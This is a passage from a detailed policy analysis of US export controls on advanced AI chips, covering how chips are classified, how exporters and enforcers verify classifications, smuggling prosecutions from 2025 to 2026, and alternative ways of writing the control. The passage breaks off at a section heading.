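When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the presumption, a foundry that could not overcome it needed a license for every destination. But the license table in the January 2025 text mistakenly applied the worldwide requirement to all of 3A090 "except 3A090.a", which left out the chips BIS wanted to cover. BIS corrected the table in February 2025 and confirmed that chips covered by the presumption had needed a license worldwide since January 31, while other 3A090.a chips still needed one only for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

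The correction reprinted another mistake. Under the note's last paragraph, foundries must presume that a chip is for data centers if its transistor count is "below 30 billion", which is the opposite of what the routes provide. When BIS explained the January rule, it had described the paragraph as covering chips that exceed the limit, so foundries could tell what it meant.

The worldwide requirement was soon also in doubt because it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not being enforced. In August 2026, the House Select Committee on China warned that foundries might conclude they no longer needed licenses to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. It asked BIS either to issue guidance or to write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the rule.

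BIS repealed the worldwide requirement in November 2026 but kept the presumption. Its summary of the new rule does not mention a separate worldwide requirement for foundries. The presumption therefore probably matters now only for chips going to a country to which 3A090.a exports need a license, or to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. That would also explain why BIS narrowed the routes for designers in those places and left them open for others.

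On this reading, the Taiwanese foundry could return the Canadian company's gaming chips to Canada without a license, even though it has to presume they are for data centers. It would normally need a license to send them to Malaysia for packaging, which is a large industry there.

### Objections from packagers and designers

South Korean companies have reason to worry about the narrowing even though their own status has not changed. 이 counts six of them among the 24 approved OSATs: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the OSAT route, and an OSAT's attestation no longer helps those in the listed countries. Samsung could lose both manufacturing and packaging orders from such companies. The newspaper published its report a day after BIS released the rule, so it describes the industry's fears rather than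 actual lost orders.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* cites reports that foundries had already stopped shipping orders for packaging in China, even to sites belonging to approved OSATs. The analysis, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote for the Washington research institute, advised Chinese designers to switch to approved OSATs outside China. The November rule appears to have ruled out that option.

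The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for the US chip industry, makes the most detailed objections in its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). One is that a foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it ships a wafer, but the attestation is about a finished package that cannot exist until after the wafer arrives. The OSAT can therefore describe only what it plans to build. This is a real difficulty, but the foundry can count the transistors on each die, and the OSAT knows how many dies the customer has asked it to put in a package. Requiring the OSAT to report any later change of plan would address most of the remaining risk.

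The Semiconductor Industry Association also asked BIS to exempt some chips that pose little danger. Designers often test new ideas on wafers shared with other customers, and each design may yield only a few hundred dies. The association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer each time. It wanted a similar exemption for chips that a foundry makes only to test its own process, since the foundry may have to send them to an OSAT and get them back. A few hundred dies would not be enough to train a large AI model, so these requests seem reasonable, provided that BIS stops customers from repeatedly placing the same small order.

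Two further requests concern gaps in the text. Foundries add "dummy" transistors that do no calculations but help keep the wafer's surface even, and BIS has not made clear whether to count them. It also has not said whether a subsidiary of an approved company is approved too. The question about subsidiaries may matter more since November 2026. An American company's design office in Malaysia could be a trusted designer if it shares its parent's status, or a designer in a listed country if it does not.

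### Transistors as a substitute for purpose

A transistor count is much easier to verify than a designer's intentions, and a company like Sophgo cannot change it by lying on a form. But it doesn't measure a chip's purpose or how fast the chip can do AI calculations. An AI chip can use far more of its transistors to multiply numbers than a laptop processor, which may use most of its own for general computing, graphics and cache memory.

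The M3 Max has more than three times as many transistors as the current limit allows, although its TPP is well below 1,600 and it is not a data-center chip. If a small company had designed it, neither the foundry nor an OSAT could have rebutted the presumption by counting its transistors. CSIS likewise says that advanced chips too slow for 3A090 can still need a license because the exporter cannot get a reliable attestation.

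The test can also miss chips that BIS wants to control. The American company Groq's first AI chip, made on a 14-nanometer process and sold for data centers, has about 27 billion transistors and no HBM. It performs 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 6,000 and it belongs in 3A090.a. An OSAT could still truthfully attest that it was below the limit. BIS argued that a chip below the limit is very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. That is probably true of most chips, but a designer trying to evade the control would design a chip that is an exception.

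The same example weakens the industry's main proposal, which is to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. The association argued that such chips are unlikely to be used for training AI. Groq's design scaled down to 10 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,200 and a performance density of about 8. That is still enough for 3A090.a if the chip is for data centers. An exemption limited to much smaller chips, or to chips from designers who have passed the 21-question check, would be safer.

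BIS expected the costs to be modest. In January 2025 it estimated that the rule would add only 375 license applications a year, presumably because most designers could use one of the three routes. That estimate may now be too low, because it predates the change for designers in the countries that lost two of those routes. Companies can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027, and many are likely to complain about the cost for ordinary phone, car and camera chips.

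## How exporters and enforcers check a chip's classification

Suppose an animation studio in Shanghai orders 40 RTX 6000 Ada workstation cards from a reseller in California. The cards fall under 3A090.a regardless of their intended use, so the reseller can ship them without a license only if they are not designed or marketed for data centers. Several companies and officials will handle the cards before they leave the country, and most will rely on someone else's documents.

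### The maker's ECCN and a ruling from BIS

The reseller will probably start with the ECCN that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia knows the die area, the number of active cores and its own plans for the product, so nobody is better placed to classify it. But the reseller can't tell from the ECCN whether License Exception NAC is available, because a card this fast has the same ECCN either way.

The published ECCN is more informative for the slower RTX 5880 Ada, which is outside 3A090 only if it is not designed or marketed for data centers. The Department of Justice said in a Texas federal court filing that ECCNs categorize items by their technical characteristics. That fairly describes most of the control list, but nobody could determine the RTX 5880 Ada's ECCN from those characteristics alone.

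A reseller that doubts the maker's classification of a chip can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion under section 748.3 of the EAR. To request a classification, the reseller submits brochures and technical specifications through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system, and BIS replies with the ECCN. In an advisory opinion, BIS interprets a rule or says whether a particular transaction needs a license. The EAR give BIS 14 days to answer a classification request and 30 days to issue an advisory opinion.

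A classification request suits the RTX 5880 Ada because BIS must decide whether the exclusion applies before it can assign the ECCN. For the RTX 6000 Ada, the reseller would do better to ask for an advisory opinion or file a NAC notification.

BIS classifies a product from documents and does not normally test it. Its ruling is good evidence of how it would classify the card described in the application, but the application may be incomplete. An applicant that sends the datasheet but leaves out the maker's list of certified servers may get a ruling that does not protect it. A ruling can also go out of date if the maker later starts advertising the card for servers. Exporters already have to keep their records for five years, and a careful one would keep dated copies of the maker's sales material with the ruling.

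### The NAC notification

The reseller of the RTX 6000 Adas has to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping. The reseller must provide its name and contact details, the model, its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and the data sheet or a similar document on its design and marketing. The reseller must also name the purchaser, the end user and everyone who will receive the goods on the way, and state the quantity, value and expected use.

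BIS can compare the two performance figures with its own information and look up the companies, but it can't tell from a form whether the studio will use the cards for animation or resell them.

Each notification can name only one ultimate consignee (the last company to receive the goods) and one end user, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returns any that name more. A reseller supplying three studios must therefore file three times. Distributors cannot be parties to a notification. This rule presumably covers only distributors that receive the goods, since BIS clearly expects companies other than the chip maker to file. The rule makes NAC hard to use for stock that a Chinese wholesaler hopes to sell later.

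The 25 days begin when SNAP-R registers the notification. If BIS wants a license application, it tells the exporter within that time. Otherwise, on the twenty-fifth day, BIS's tracking system, STELA, posts either a confirmation number beginning with A or a notice that the exporter can't use NAC.

Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls*, a trade press report, notes that BIS can refuse a card in this review even if it meets every technical condition. BIS's decisions are therefore poor guidance on what "designed or marketed for data centers" means, because a refusal may mean that BIS regards the card as a data-center product or only that it distrusts the buyer.

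The buyer's importance was also why BIS did not publish a list of eligible chips. That is a good reason not to approve shipments by model, since 40 cards for a studio and 4,000 for an unknown company raise different concerns. But it is a weaker reason not to say which models BIS considers to be for data centers, because BIS could publish those opinions and still review every buyer. Exporters would benefit most when they use License Exception ACA or rely on the exclusion, because BIS does not review those shipments in advance. However, a maker could start marketing its card to data centers after BIS had listed it as not for data centers.

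### The export filing and the invoice

With a confirmation number, the reseller can complete the export filing in the Automated Export System, the government's database of outgoing shipments. The reseller enters the code C67, which stands for NAC, and puts the confirmation number in the license number field.

Classification 5A992.z covers certain encryption products that contain an advanced chip. For a card with this classification, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells the exporter to enter only 5A992 as the ECCN and to begin the written description of the goods with ".z".

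The commercial invoice has to state that US export law governs the goods, and sellers commonly add the ECCN. This helps the freight company and the next owner, who may never see the export filing.

Officials can search the filings for shipments marked ".z" that have neither a license number nor a NAC confirmation. They can also compare the declared quantity with the one in the notification, but neither check verifies what the shipment contains. A search for ".z" would also miss a card that the exporter believes is excluded, because the exporter has no reason to add the mark. RTX 5880 Adas can be exported as ordinary graphics cards, and customs officers would have to notice the model name to question the classification.

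### Examining a seized card

An officer who opens the box has more evidence to check. Some of it is visible immediately, and some requires using a computer or taking the product apart.

| Evidence | What it can show | How someone could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The claimed brand, model and serial number | Print a new label or move a real one |
| Maker's sales records for that serial number | The original model and first buyer | Copy the number from another card |
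| Device identifier | Which model the card reports to a computer | Load altered firmware |
| Firmware, the software stored on the card | Its speed and power limits | Replace it, though digital signatures make this harder on recent cards |
| Marking on the die | Which version of the die the card contains | Grind it off and engrave another |
| Measured speed | A minimum for what the card can do | Lower its clock speed or power limit |

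These checks are most useful in combination. An RTX 4090 normally reports the identifier 2684 and has a die marked AD102-300. The slower RTX 4090 D normally reports 2685 and has a die marked AD102-250. If a card reports 2685 but has an AD102-300 die, the officer could use diagnostic software to count its active cores, since the RTX 4090 D has fewer than the RTX 4090.

A speed test can more easily prove that a card is over a limit than under it. TPP depends on theoretical peak speed, which real programs rarely reach. If an RTX 4090 D ran at 90 percent of its peak in a test, its TPP would appear to be about 4,240 instead of about 4,707. A laboratory would get a better figure by calculating the peak from the chip's circuits and maximum clock speed.

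To calculate performance density, the laboratory also needs the die area. It can usually remove the heat sink and measure the exposed silicon, then check which manufacturing process the maker used. A chip with several dies takes longer because the laboratory must determine which ones count toward the area.

### Why a laboratory can't settle purpose

These checks could still leave the California reseller's case undecided, because the RTX 6000 Ada and the L40S server card have the same die and almost the same TPP and performance density. The L40S needs a license, but the RTX 6000 Ada can ship under License Exception NAC if it is not designed or marketed for data centers.

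A laboratory could report that one card has a fan and the other does not, which is useful evidence of design. But investigators would need the maker's emails, price lists and contracts to find out whether a salesperson had offered the RTX 6000 Ada to a cloud company. They can get a court to order an American company to hand these over, but they may need another government's help if the maker is abroad.

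The January 2026 rule on chips for China illustrates the division. An exporter who wants case-by-case review of an application to sell H200s, for instance, must have an independent laboratory examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to confirm four figures:

- total processing performance
- total memory bandwidth
- the combined speed of the chip's connections to the outside
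- the amount of memory in the chip's own package

No figure may exceed the one in the license application. The applicant must also report the chip's maximum power draw and explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch. This makes BIS less likely to overlook a faster version sold under an old name.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. No company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it. The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, so the laboratory has some reason to keep the exporter happy. BIS can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to the more favorable review until it finds another laboratory that qualifies.

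The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip, but the rule sets no minimum sample size. If every chip in a shipment is faster than the exporter claims, testing a handful will reveal it. Sampling is less likely to catch a partial swap. If someone replaces 20 chips in a shipment of 1,000 with a faster model and the laboratory tests 30 at random, it has about a 54 percent chance of missing all 20. The rule also doesn't require the laboratory to seal the boxes, so someone could make the swap after the test.

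According to Pillsbury, the more favorable review applies only to exports from the United States, so a company has to import foreign-made chips before it can send them to China under this policy. That adds cost and delay, but it means an American laboratory can test the chips and American customs officers can inspect them.

The laboratory does not have to say what the chips are for, since the H200 is plainly a data-center product. To learn how the buyer will use the chips, BIS relies on documents from the exporter. The exporter certifies that the chips are not for military use and describes the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. It also lists any customers from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, that will use the chips remotely. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

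The same kind of test could show whether an RTX 4090 D is below the 4,800 limit, but no amount of laboratory testing could determine whether the RTX 5880 Ada qualifies for the exclusion.

### Red flags about data-center buyers

An exporter is in a better position to look into a buyer than a laboratory is. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) listed eleven warning signs, which export lawyers call red flags. Several concern the buyer's history and address:

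- It bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or has bought many more since.
- It gives only a residential address for a quantity that no individual would need.
- It has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language.
- It shares an address with a company on a US sanctions or export blacklist.

Two of the red flags are specific to data centers. One is that the data center can't or won't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run the chips. The other is that a company renting out computing power can't or won't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS advises exporters to get written confirmation from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It also recommends visiting the site or sending an independent auditor.

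The Shanghai studio's location alone raises a red flag, because the list includes any purchaser in a country where exporting these chips requires a license. The reseller has to look into a red flag, but it doesn't forbid the sale. The reseller might ask when the studio was founded, who owns it and where it will install the cards. An order from a studio that wanted 4,000 cards and gave a freight company's address would be much harder to explain.

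BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can supply at least 10 megawatts to servers with advanced chips. The November 2026 control on remote access applies at a much smaller scale, starting at 12 million TPP. About 760 H200s would reach that threshold, drawing roughly 1 megawatt with their servers. An exporter that gave extra scrutiny only to sites of 10 megawatts or more could miss many that the newer control covers.

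Morrison Foerster explains that this control depends on the exporter's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS warns exporters not to "self-blind", so a reseller can't protect itself by not asking what 800 H200s are for.

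Red flags concern the transaction and do not change a chip's classification. The 2025 guidance covers only goods in 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the .z paragraphs, so it does not directly address an excluded gaming card such as the RTX 5080. BIS's older, more general know-your-customer advice still applies to sales of these cards.

The recommended paperwork can become evidence against a seller of gaming cards. A reseller that asks a data center to confirm its power and cooling before supplying RTX 4090s creates a record that it knew where the cards were going. If it had also approached the data center and offered the cards for its servers, that record would help prove that it marketed them for data centers. The reseller should still ask, because otherwise it would be ignoring a use that may require a license.

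### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The criminal cases of these two years mostly involve cruder deceptions than a carefully worded brochure. The clearest example of misclassification comes from Operation Gatekeeper, which the Department of Justice described in a December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. According to the criminal complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, his associates bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries who falsely said that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers allegedly called the goods generic computer parts.

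A new sticker does not change the data a computer reads from a chip, so an inspector could have identified the goods quickly by plugging them into a suitable computer. Prosecutors also accused Benlin Yuan, the head of an IT company in Virginia, of helping to recruit people to inspect the mislabeled chips and agreeing to tell them not to mention China. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) calls these inspections a sham.

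Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities in a related case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s and falsified the shipping papers. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors charged Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods, which carries the same maximum, and Yuan with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries up to 20 years. The Wire China reported that both pleaded not guilty, and that the government announced the case on the same day it agreed to let H200s go to China. That decision is no defense for past shipments, because exporters needed a license then and still need one now.

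In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran a California company called ALX Solutions, with violating the same act. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* says that a shipment in December 2024 had a false label and contained chips that needed a license for China. Investigators found at least 20 earlier shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The supposed customers there had not paid ALX. Bank records showed payments from companies in Hong Kong and China instead, including one of $1 million, and were better evidence of the destination than the labels on the boxes.

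Four people indicted in Florida in November 2025 allegedly used fake contracts and false paperwork to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia, according to investingLive (2025), citing Reuters. The authorities also intercepted attempts to ship 50 H200s and ten Hewlett-Packard supercomputers with H100s through Thailand.

The largest case concerns servers from the American company Super Micro. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged three people linked to the company over the diversion of at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to dummy servers.

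If that account is right, an inspector who only compared serial numbers with the paperwork would have found nothing wrong, but switching on a few servers would have exposed the dummies. Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts. Three were conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), and the fourth was obstruction of justice, according to Patel. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in March 2027.

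Prosecutors brought another large case in October 2026, this time against Greg Lui, who owned a technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He faces three counts.

The chips named in these cases, the A100, H100, H200 and B200, are all data-center products, so the defendants had little room to argue about the exclusion. None of the cases appears to have depended on whether a gaming or workstation card was "designed or marketed" for data centers. That isn't surprising, because a fake label gives prosecutors evidence of both the violation and the intent behind it, which an ambiguous datasheet may not. The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, also seems to be about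 where chips went. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials suspect the company of sending chips to restricted destinations.

### Honest mistakes and crimes

BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company that exports goods without a required license, even if the company believed it didn't need one. The maximum under the Export Control Reform Act is $300,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. BIS can also bar the company from exporting, which may cost it more than the fine.

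Violating the act is a crime only if the violation is willful, which broadly means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but sentences can be far shorter. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reported that a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to illegally export AI chips to China.

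Suppose a reseller sends 100 RTX 5880 Adas to Shanghai at $7,000 each. It read the datasheet, which mentions only workstations, and relied on the maker's published ECCN. BIS later finds that the maker's sales staff had privately offered the card to a cloud company for its servers. If BIS treats that as marketing for data centers, the reseller needed a license for every card and could face a civil penalty of up to $1.4 million. It has committed no crime, because it did not know it was doing anything wrong.

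BIS would have good reason to be lenient. Under its penalty guidelines, it considers how much the exporter knew, how seriously the exporter took compliance and whether it voluntarily reported the violation. BIS often closes minor cases with a warning letter. The reseller's dated copies of the datasheet and the ECCN table would be its best evidence that the mistake was reasonable, though they would not change the card's classification.

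The reseller would be in a weaker position if it had known about the offer to the cloud company but believed that a private offer did not count as marketing, because its mistake would be about the law, not the facts. For a civil penalty, this would make the violation look more careless. In a criminal trial, an honest belief that no license was necessary could still be a defence, and the vagueness of "marketed" would make that belief more credible. A jury would be less likely to accept this defence from a reseller that had deleted the emails or described the cards as computer parts.

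An exporter can't keep treating a misclassification as an honest mistake after learning of it. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells the reseller that the RTX 5880 Ada needs a license and it ships another 100 anyway, prosecutors have a much stronger case for willfulness. The reseller also can't simply keep servicing the first 100 cards or help the buyer resell them, because BIS prohibits anyone from going ahead with a transaction when they know that a violation has occurred. It would first have to report the mistake and ask BIS for permission.

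## Other ways to write the control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already seeking better wording when it issued the October 2023 rule. In the fifth of seven questions to the public in the rule's preamble, it asked how to narrow 3A090 to chips that raise concerns about training large AI models, and how to define more specifically which chips are not designed or marketed for data centers.

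BIS does not appear to have adopted a more specific definition since then, but it has followed up on at least two of the other questions it asked. One was how to help chip factories recognize controlled products. In January 2025, BIS issued the foundry rule, which it presented as a response to public requests. Another was what to do about customers who rent computing power to develop AI models, which the November 2026 rule partly addresses.

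### The industry's answer

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the US chip industry's revenue, replied in January 2024 but did not offer a definition of a non-datacenter chip. It suggested that BIS discuss more detailed technical limits with its advisory committees, and it asked for a "mass market exclusion" for chips that BIS cannot effectively control because of how companies sell them.

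The association modeled its proposal on an existing note on software. A chip would fall outside 3A090 if shops sold it from stock without restriction and the customer could install it without much help from the supplier. This test is simpler than the mass market test for encryption products, under which BIS can also consider quantities and typical customers.

The RTX 5080 would stay outside 3A090 under this test. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would no longer be covered, because the association did not propose a limit on performance. The L4 might also be excluded, since online retailers sell it singly and anyone with a suitable server can install one about as easily as a gaming card.

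The association has a point that BIS can't do much about a card sold in thousands of shops, but the exclusion would treat a buyer of 4,000 cards the same as a buyer of one.

The association also proposed defining a "datacenter" as a facility that provides "shared access to applications and data" through a complex network of computing and storage equipment. It wanted to separate data centers that several customers share to train models from smaller sites that run finished ones. However, a company that trains models on its own cluster might argue that the definition doesn't apply because it doesn't share access with anyone. The definition could also cover a dentist's office server, which arguably provides shared access to applications and data, and only the word "complex" might exclude it. The association seems to have seen the need for numerical limits, because it also suggested a definition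 with technical thresholds, like the one BIS uses for supercomputers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's most useful proposal may be its request that BIS open License Exception NAC to data-center chips with a TPP below 4,800, however high their performance density. An exporter could then send L4s to China after notifying BIS, without applying for a license. BIS added the density condition because buyers can link many smaller chips, so the association goes too far in saying there is no logical reason for density to matter below 4,800. But the change would give exporters of the RTX 5880 Ada a safe route, because they could notify BIS without having to prove that the card is only for workstations.

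### Limits on memory bandwidth

BIS could also drop purpose from the test and use only numerical limits. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considered a limit on computing power alone in CNAS's *America's Commercial Sanctions on China Could Get Much Worse*, an article from when BIS still counted connection speed. Such a limit would be simpler but would have to cover weaker chips. The article warned that it could catch graphics processors for video games, a market worth $40 billion the year before. BIS ran into this problem in October 2023 and added the non-datacenter exclusion to deal with it.

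Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, might separate the products better. The US government first used it to restrict Nvidia's H20, a server chip designed for China. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, so it is just outside 3A090 even though it is plainly for data centers. But it can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, which needs a license.

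The H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second, once for each new token, and the H100 about 48 times. The H20 could therefore answer a single user faster than the H100, despite having only 15 percent of its TPP. The H100 would be faster when serving many users at once, because it could use each reading of the model for all of them.

In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the U.S. government now required a license to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The government did not publish the limits, but the *Financial Times* reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers they were 1,400 gigabytes per second for memory, 1,100 for connections and 1,700 for both together. The government began granting licenses for the H20 that August.

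The memory limit alone would sort Nvidia's products like this:

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | At or above 1,400? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | Servers | 1,940 | 300 | No |
| L40S | Servers | 5,864 | 864 | No |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,602 | 960 | No |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,284 | 1,008 | No |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 1,792 | Yes |
| H20 | Servers | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
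| H200 | Servers | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |

The limit covers the two server chips with high-bandwidth memory, but it misses the L4 and L40S and also covers a gaming card. BIS would have to lower the limit to 300 to cover the L4, and that lower limit would also cover most gaming cards.

Nvidia also adapted quickly. At the start of 2025 it was selling Chinese gamers the RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of about 4,750 and the full memory bandwidth of the RTX 5090. In August it introduced a second version with the same computing speed but only 1,344 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Nvidia apparently believed that the new limits, unlike 3A090, applied to a gaming card of that speed.

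The January 2026 rule uses memory bandwidth for the opposite purpose, to decide which chips the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will treat more leniently. It sets limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for bandwidth. BIS gives AMD's MI325X as an example of an eligible chip. That chip has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second.

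Numerical limits work well at this end of the market. The RTX 5090 has less than a third of the permitted TPP, so BIS could set the limit without considering what a chip was for. Numerical limits alone work poorly for the L4, the RTX 5080 and the workstation cards.

### Chips that are only good for games

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, looked for technical limits that would work better. They estimated how fast a language model would run on each of many possible chip designs that comply with the existing rules.

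A chip runs a language model in two stages. In prefill, it processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory. The best compliant designs were 4 percent faster than a restricted chip at prefill and 27 percent faster at decoding. The larger gain at decoding makes sense, because the thresholds of 3A090 limit arithmetic, through TPP, but not memory bandwidth.

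TPP alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a chip runs AI models. Ning and Wentzlaff found that adding limits on a chip's architecture made its performance easier to predict, narrowing the spread of results by a factor of up to 42.4. For example, if designs with the same TPP produced anywhere from 50 to 474 tokens per second, a range of 424, the combined limits would at best shrink that range to 10.

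They also suggest that architectural limits could replace the distinction based on marketing. Policymakers would define a type of chip that runs games well but is inherently slow at AI, and exempt it from the control. A laboratory could then classify a chip without anyone reviewing internal emails, and a maker could not change the result by changing its marketing materials.

The obvious difficulty is that some data center and gaming cards, such as the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti, share a die. Nvidia would need to make separate dies or permanently disable some circuits. Nvidia's DLSS software also uses a neural network to generate parts of the picture in games, on the same circuits that run language models, so a card that was bad at AI would be worse at games. Since a new chip takes years to design, BIS would still need the old phrase for the cards already on sale. The study's performance results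 are for running models, so they do not show that the same limits would hold back training.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended that BIS keep the current distinction for now but eventually replace the phrase. It said that technical definitions chip designers cannot get around are very difficult to write, and that nobody had yet proposed a good enough one. Ning and Wentzlaff have since made a technical definition look more feasible, but a chipmaker with billions of dollars at stake would search much harder for loopholes than two researchers could.

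IAPS also simulated Chinese efforts to exploit the gaming-card gap by stockpiling the cards through 2035. It found that a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of them. The best gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and had three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. The whole stockpile would probably provide at most a fifth as much computing power as the AI chips that China makes itself.

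If those forecasts are roughly right, the gap matters but BIS has time to look for a better definition. In the meantime, IAPS wanted BIS to refuse license exceptions for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI jobs. BIS can do that under NAC for a card like the RTX 5090, but not for the RTX 5080, because that card is excluded and its exporters don't need an exception.

### A built-in limit on connecting chips

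The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asked in 2023 about chips that could not work together in very large numbers. Its example was a product with up to 256 AI chips that could exchange data quickly with each other but could not communicate with anything outside the product at more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic key stored in tamperproof hardware. BIS would then exempt the product from 3A090 and 4A090.

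One gigabyte per second is extremely slow for this purpose. In a typical H100 cluster, each chip has a network link of about 50 gigabytes per second, so a group of 256 chips can send 12,800 gigabytes per second. Suppose two such groups train copies of a model with 70 billion parameters and combine their updates after every step. At 16 bits per parameter, each group has to send 140 gigabytes per step, which takes about a hundredth of a second at full speed and 140 seconds under the limit.

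The buyer could still train a model inside one group, but not a very large model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 256 H100s would need about three years to perform that many operations.

This is the most direct answer to BIS's stated concern, because the exporter would not have to know what the chip was for or who would use it. But the example would go out of date as chips improve. With B200s, the same training run would take less than a year and a half, so it would be better for BIS to limit the group's total TPP instead of the number of chips.

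Software can also reduce how much chips need to communicate. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work separately for long periods, and reported that it needed 500 times less communication than the usual method. A delay of 140 seconds is tolerable if it occurs only once every 500 steps. The limit would also do very little to stop a buyer from running finished models, because text uses very little bandwidth.

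BIS was right to ask for protection in hardware, because changing a driver can remove some limits. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. The Puro-2B team likewise changed a driver to let its RTX 5090s exchange data directly.

The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that built-in limits would hurt its members beyond the engineering expense, because foreign customers would worry that the US government could monitor their chips. This concern was reasonable, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. The association also doubted that anyone could track the more than one trillion semiconductors that companies ship each year. This objection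 is weaker because nearly all of them are ordinary components, and a connection limit doesn't require tracking.

### A list of named products

BIS could instead publish the names of the products it controls. A distributor could then look up the RTX 5880 Ada instead of guessing how Nvidia had designed or marketed it. The government has named products in private letters to chip makers, including one in August 2022 that required Nvidia to get licenses for the A100 and H100. Such a letter directly binds only the company that receives it, so it gives other exporters little help.

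Makers choose their products' names, and Nvidia had the A800 ready for China within about three months of that letter. The H20 requirement avoided this weakness by covering any other chip with the same bandwidth, but exporters then have to check technical figures again. Names can also be too broad. "RTX PRO 6000" covers a server card and two workstation cards, and "RTX 4090" could describe both a new gaming card and one that a workshop has rebuilt for servers.

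A list can distort competition too. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that when BIS licenses one company's product, competitors must rely on rumors and market research to learn whether BIS would license theirs. It asked BIS to publish the kinds of products it had licensed, with their main features, and to speed up applications for comparable ones. BIS would need to take similar care with a published list of controlled cards, because a card it had not yet examined would have an advantage over a rival on the list.

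A list would work best as a supplement to the phrase, like the incomplete list that Easterbrook suggested for rifle scopes.

### Control by actual use

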